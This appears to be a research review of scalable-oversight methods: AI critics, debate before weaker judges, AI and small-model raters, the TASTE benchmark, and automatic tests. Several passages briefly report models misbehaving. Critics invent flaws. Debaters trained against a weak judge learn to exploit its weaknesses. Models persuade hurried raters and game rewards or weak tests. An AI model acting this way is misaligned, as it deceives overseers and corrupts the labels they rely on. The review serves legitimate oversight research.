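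*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, on code that another model had written. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise.

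Elasky and colleagues' own experiments have no human raters, but they give a good idea of when a critique is useful. A stronger model answers a question and argues for its answer, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, has no critic. The questions were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

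| Stronger model and judge | Questions | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
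| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, although the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The researchers knew which answers were correct, so these are gains in accuracy. Most of the improvement came from judges approving wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejecting right answers about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

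A critic can be better than the judge at solving the problems and still not help. The first and third pairings had almost the same gap in solving ability, about nine points, yet only the first benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also did far less checking of their own after seeing the critique, and mostly summarised its objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a human rater with three minutes per answer could easily summarise the critique instead of checking it, too.

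Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a developer can show raters a single critique instead of an exchange. Before doing so, it should give the critic and the raters the same gold questions separately. The critiques probably won't help unless the critic does better than the raters, and even then the developer has to find out whether raters can check its claims. A non-expert can run a program on the input that a critique names, but may not be able to assess a claim about how two drugs interact unless the critique quotes a source.

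### Debate before a less informed judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped each side would expose the flaws in the other's case, so the judge would only have to follow the argument.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier results on debate as mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A shortage of expertise falls somewhere between these two cases, because the rater can read both answers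 in full but the models may know pharmacology that the rater doesn't.

Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people in five experiments. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single model instead argued for one statement, which could be the false one. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

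| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One-sided argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the first and last changes are statistically significant (p = 0.028 for both). The result in the second row is too weak to support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carries over to related points.

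The truth of each statement was known, so debate raised accuracy and not just agreement. But the judges in the first row started below chance, at 41.3%, and ended at 57.6%. Random guessing would have brought them to 50%, so about half of the improvement could come from giving up a wrong belief without adopting a better one. The percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 people right before the debate and 53 after it. In a group of that size, 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. It is also poor accuracy for a rater. Under the squared formula, a label at 57.6% carries about 2% of the signal in a perfect label, and one at 65.3% carries about 9%.

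The one-sided argument is the closest of these conditions to ordinary rating, where a person reads a model's answer and its reasons. It didn't help. If the model argued for the false statement about half the time, people who believed everything it wrote would score near 50%, and people who ignored it would stay near 51%. The observed average of 48.8% is consistent with both explanations. Only separate results for true and false arguments would show whether people were over-relying on the model.

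Human judges did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where they judged 70.1% of disputed factual claims correctly after a debate. Every type of judge was more accurate after a debate than after a one-sided argument. GPT-4o (69.8%) and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B (70.7%) did about as well as the human judges, and AI judges instructed to take on human personas reached 78.5%. For claims like these, a developer might get equally good verdicts from an AI judge.

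In Carro and colleagues' trial, however, debate was less reliable for AI judges than for people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models knew most of the answers before the debate, and a judge who already knows the answer has less to learn from the correct side but can still be misled by the other.

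A developer who uses debate can improve the labels by recording how confident each judge is. Carro and colleagues found that verdicts were more reliable when judges were highly confident after the debate, and that judges who began with low confidence benefited most. Discussion between judges was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a lone dissenter was more likely to switch sides when right than when wrong. The opposite was true in more diverse panels.

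None of these debater models had been trained against the judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debaters were trained against a weaker AI judge. The judge became more accurate on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, much as models trained on hurried raters' approval learned to persuade them. In a more encouraging 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, models trained with debate gamed the reward less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. Developers who train on debate verdicts should therefore keep testing the judges on gold questions throughout training.

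### AI judges in place of experts

An AI rater working alone costs far less than an expert, but it can replace one only if it reaches the same verdicts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five multiple-choice labelling tasks from finance, law and biomedicine. The models received the same written guidelines as the experts, who had already agreed on the right labels. Four leading models of the time matched the experts' labels on 64–69% of items on average.

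The averages hide large differences between tasks. The models matched the experts 84–87% of the time on one legal dataset, but only 43–47% on the other. A developer who had tested a model on the first dataset would have been wrong to trust it with legal tasks in general.

Asking a model to reason step by step lowered its average by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Two models built for longer reasoning were rarely significantly better. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

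Letting three models discuss their labels raised their accuracy and their agreement with each other. After at most two rounds, agreement was nearly perfect on all five datasets, including the legal one, where individual models had been wrong more than half the time. Agreement between AI raters, like agreement between people, is therefore not a sign of accuracy. Discussion could help only if at least one model had the right label at the start, and even then the group sometimes failed to choose it. One of the reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hardly ever changed its label, whether it was right or wrong.

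On open-ended work, an AI judge can look poor because the experts themselves disagree. The judge that Hwang and colleagues tested on long research reports matched the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, but the experts matched each other only 55.0% of the time. In an earlier benchmark they list, ResearchQA, the judge matched experts on 75% of comparisons and experts matched each other on 84%. In another, DeepResearch Bench, the figures were 71.3% and 68.4%. We can't tell from agreement alone whether such a judge is as good as one more expert or has picked up the same surface preferences as the experts.

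Skywork-Reward-V2 describes language models as more efficient and reliable than human raters on mathematics and code, partly because a rater may not be an expert in every kind of problem. It also describes AI with search tools as the only practical choice for specialised pairs when there is no money for experts. But when AI alone filtered the training data, the reward model's score rose by just 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 when people did the filtering. The paper also reports that each language model had strong biases of its own, so the researchers combined the judgments of several.

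### Training a small model to rate

A developer with a limited number of human labels can also train a small model to imitate them and have it label everything else. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, did this with models of 125 million and 500 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The small model learned from 20–30% of the human labels and then labelled the remaining pairs. A larger model trained on those labels, with each pair weighted by

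weight = 2 × (probability the small model gives to its own label) − 1

The weight is again 2p − 1, but p is now the small model's confidence instead of a rater's measured accuracy. A pair that the small model labels with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.8, and one it labels with 60% confidence gets 0.2.

With human labels on only 20% of the pairs, this method beat ordinary DPO with human labels on all of them. In a simpler version, the larger model trained only on the pairs the small model was most confident about, and it usually did better as the researchers discarded more of the less confident pairs.

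The small model's labels can be better for training than the human labels because the model may not learn many of the raters' random mistakes. The model also tends to have low confidence on close pairs, so those pairs count for less.

But another reward model measured success by comparing the larger model's answers before and after training. No person rated the answers or checked whether they were true. Each result also comes from a single training run. The experiment therefore shows closer agreement with a different AI rater, which could come from better answers or from surface features that both AI raters score highly.

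The method is least promising where experts are scarce. The small model would learn any mistake the human raters shared and could repeat it with high confidence, which would give the pairs with that mistake some of the largest weights. Twenty per cent of HH-RLHF is about 34,000 labels, far more than most developers could get from specialists. The method seems well suited to stretching ordinary ratings of everyday conversation but poorly suited to non-experts' ratings of medicine.

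### TASTE: judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on a task where even specialists have trouble agreeing. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for research on AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

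The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher on 60% of pairs. The other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so progress on other tasks has evidently not carried over to this one.

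Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the label on 77% of pairs. For each proposal, they used the score of one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person behind the label, chosen at random, and counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. The two scores in a pair often came from different people, one of whom may be a more generous scorer. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the label was 83%. If the labels are right, a judgement with a 77% chance of matching them carries about seven times as much signal as one with a 60% chance.

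Nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so TASTE measures agreement with experts, not accuracy. The 77% also applies only to clear-cut pairs. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that were both revised after discussion and strongly held, compared with 59% for strongly held preferences before discussion. A developer collecting expert labels on work like this should therefore let experts discuss their preferences and also record how confident they are.

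The models' mistakes were partly systematic. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often relied on this anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. This weakness would matter a great deal in ordinary rating, because preference labels normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Removing the question from what the models saw raised their scores on the same-question pairs by 17 points, which is only about three pairs.

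Changing the order of the two proposals also shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A developer can reduce this effect by asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities. Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but more computation didn't reliably help the other models.

### Tests and proofs in place of raters

Some answers need no rater. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code on a set of tests, and the developer can use the result directly as the reward. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, including steps that few mathematicians could follow.

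People still have to set up these checks. An expert may need to write the tests or supply the known answers, but one test can then mark any number of attempts. A weak test is risky because the model will learn to exploit its gaps during training. The programming problems in Elasky and colleagues' study came from a dataset whose makers had added tests because the old ones passed some wrong programs. A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what the person asking meant, so someone who understands both has to compare them.

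Public benchmarks can also replace some human rating of model behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattering users. Existing benchmarks measured each fault, so no one had to rate the agents' ideas to see whether they worked. The benchmarks could still miss forms of deception that their designers hadn't thought of.

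Other tasks have no answer that a program could look up. *Reward Model Benchmarking for Scalable Oversight*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists research advice as an example. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. A program can check parts of many tasks. It can check that a dose is within the permitted range and that a cited article exists, but not whether the drug suits a patient with three other illnesses. A developer can automate the first two checks and leave the last to a doctor.

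Automatic checks tend to remove the pairs that qualified people would have agreed on most easily. The remaining pairs are harder on average, so a rater's accuracy on the old mixture will overstate their accuracy on the new one. The developer should measure accuracy again, using gold questions from the tasks that the checks can't handle.
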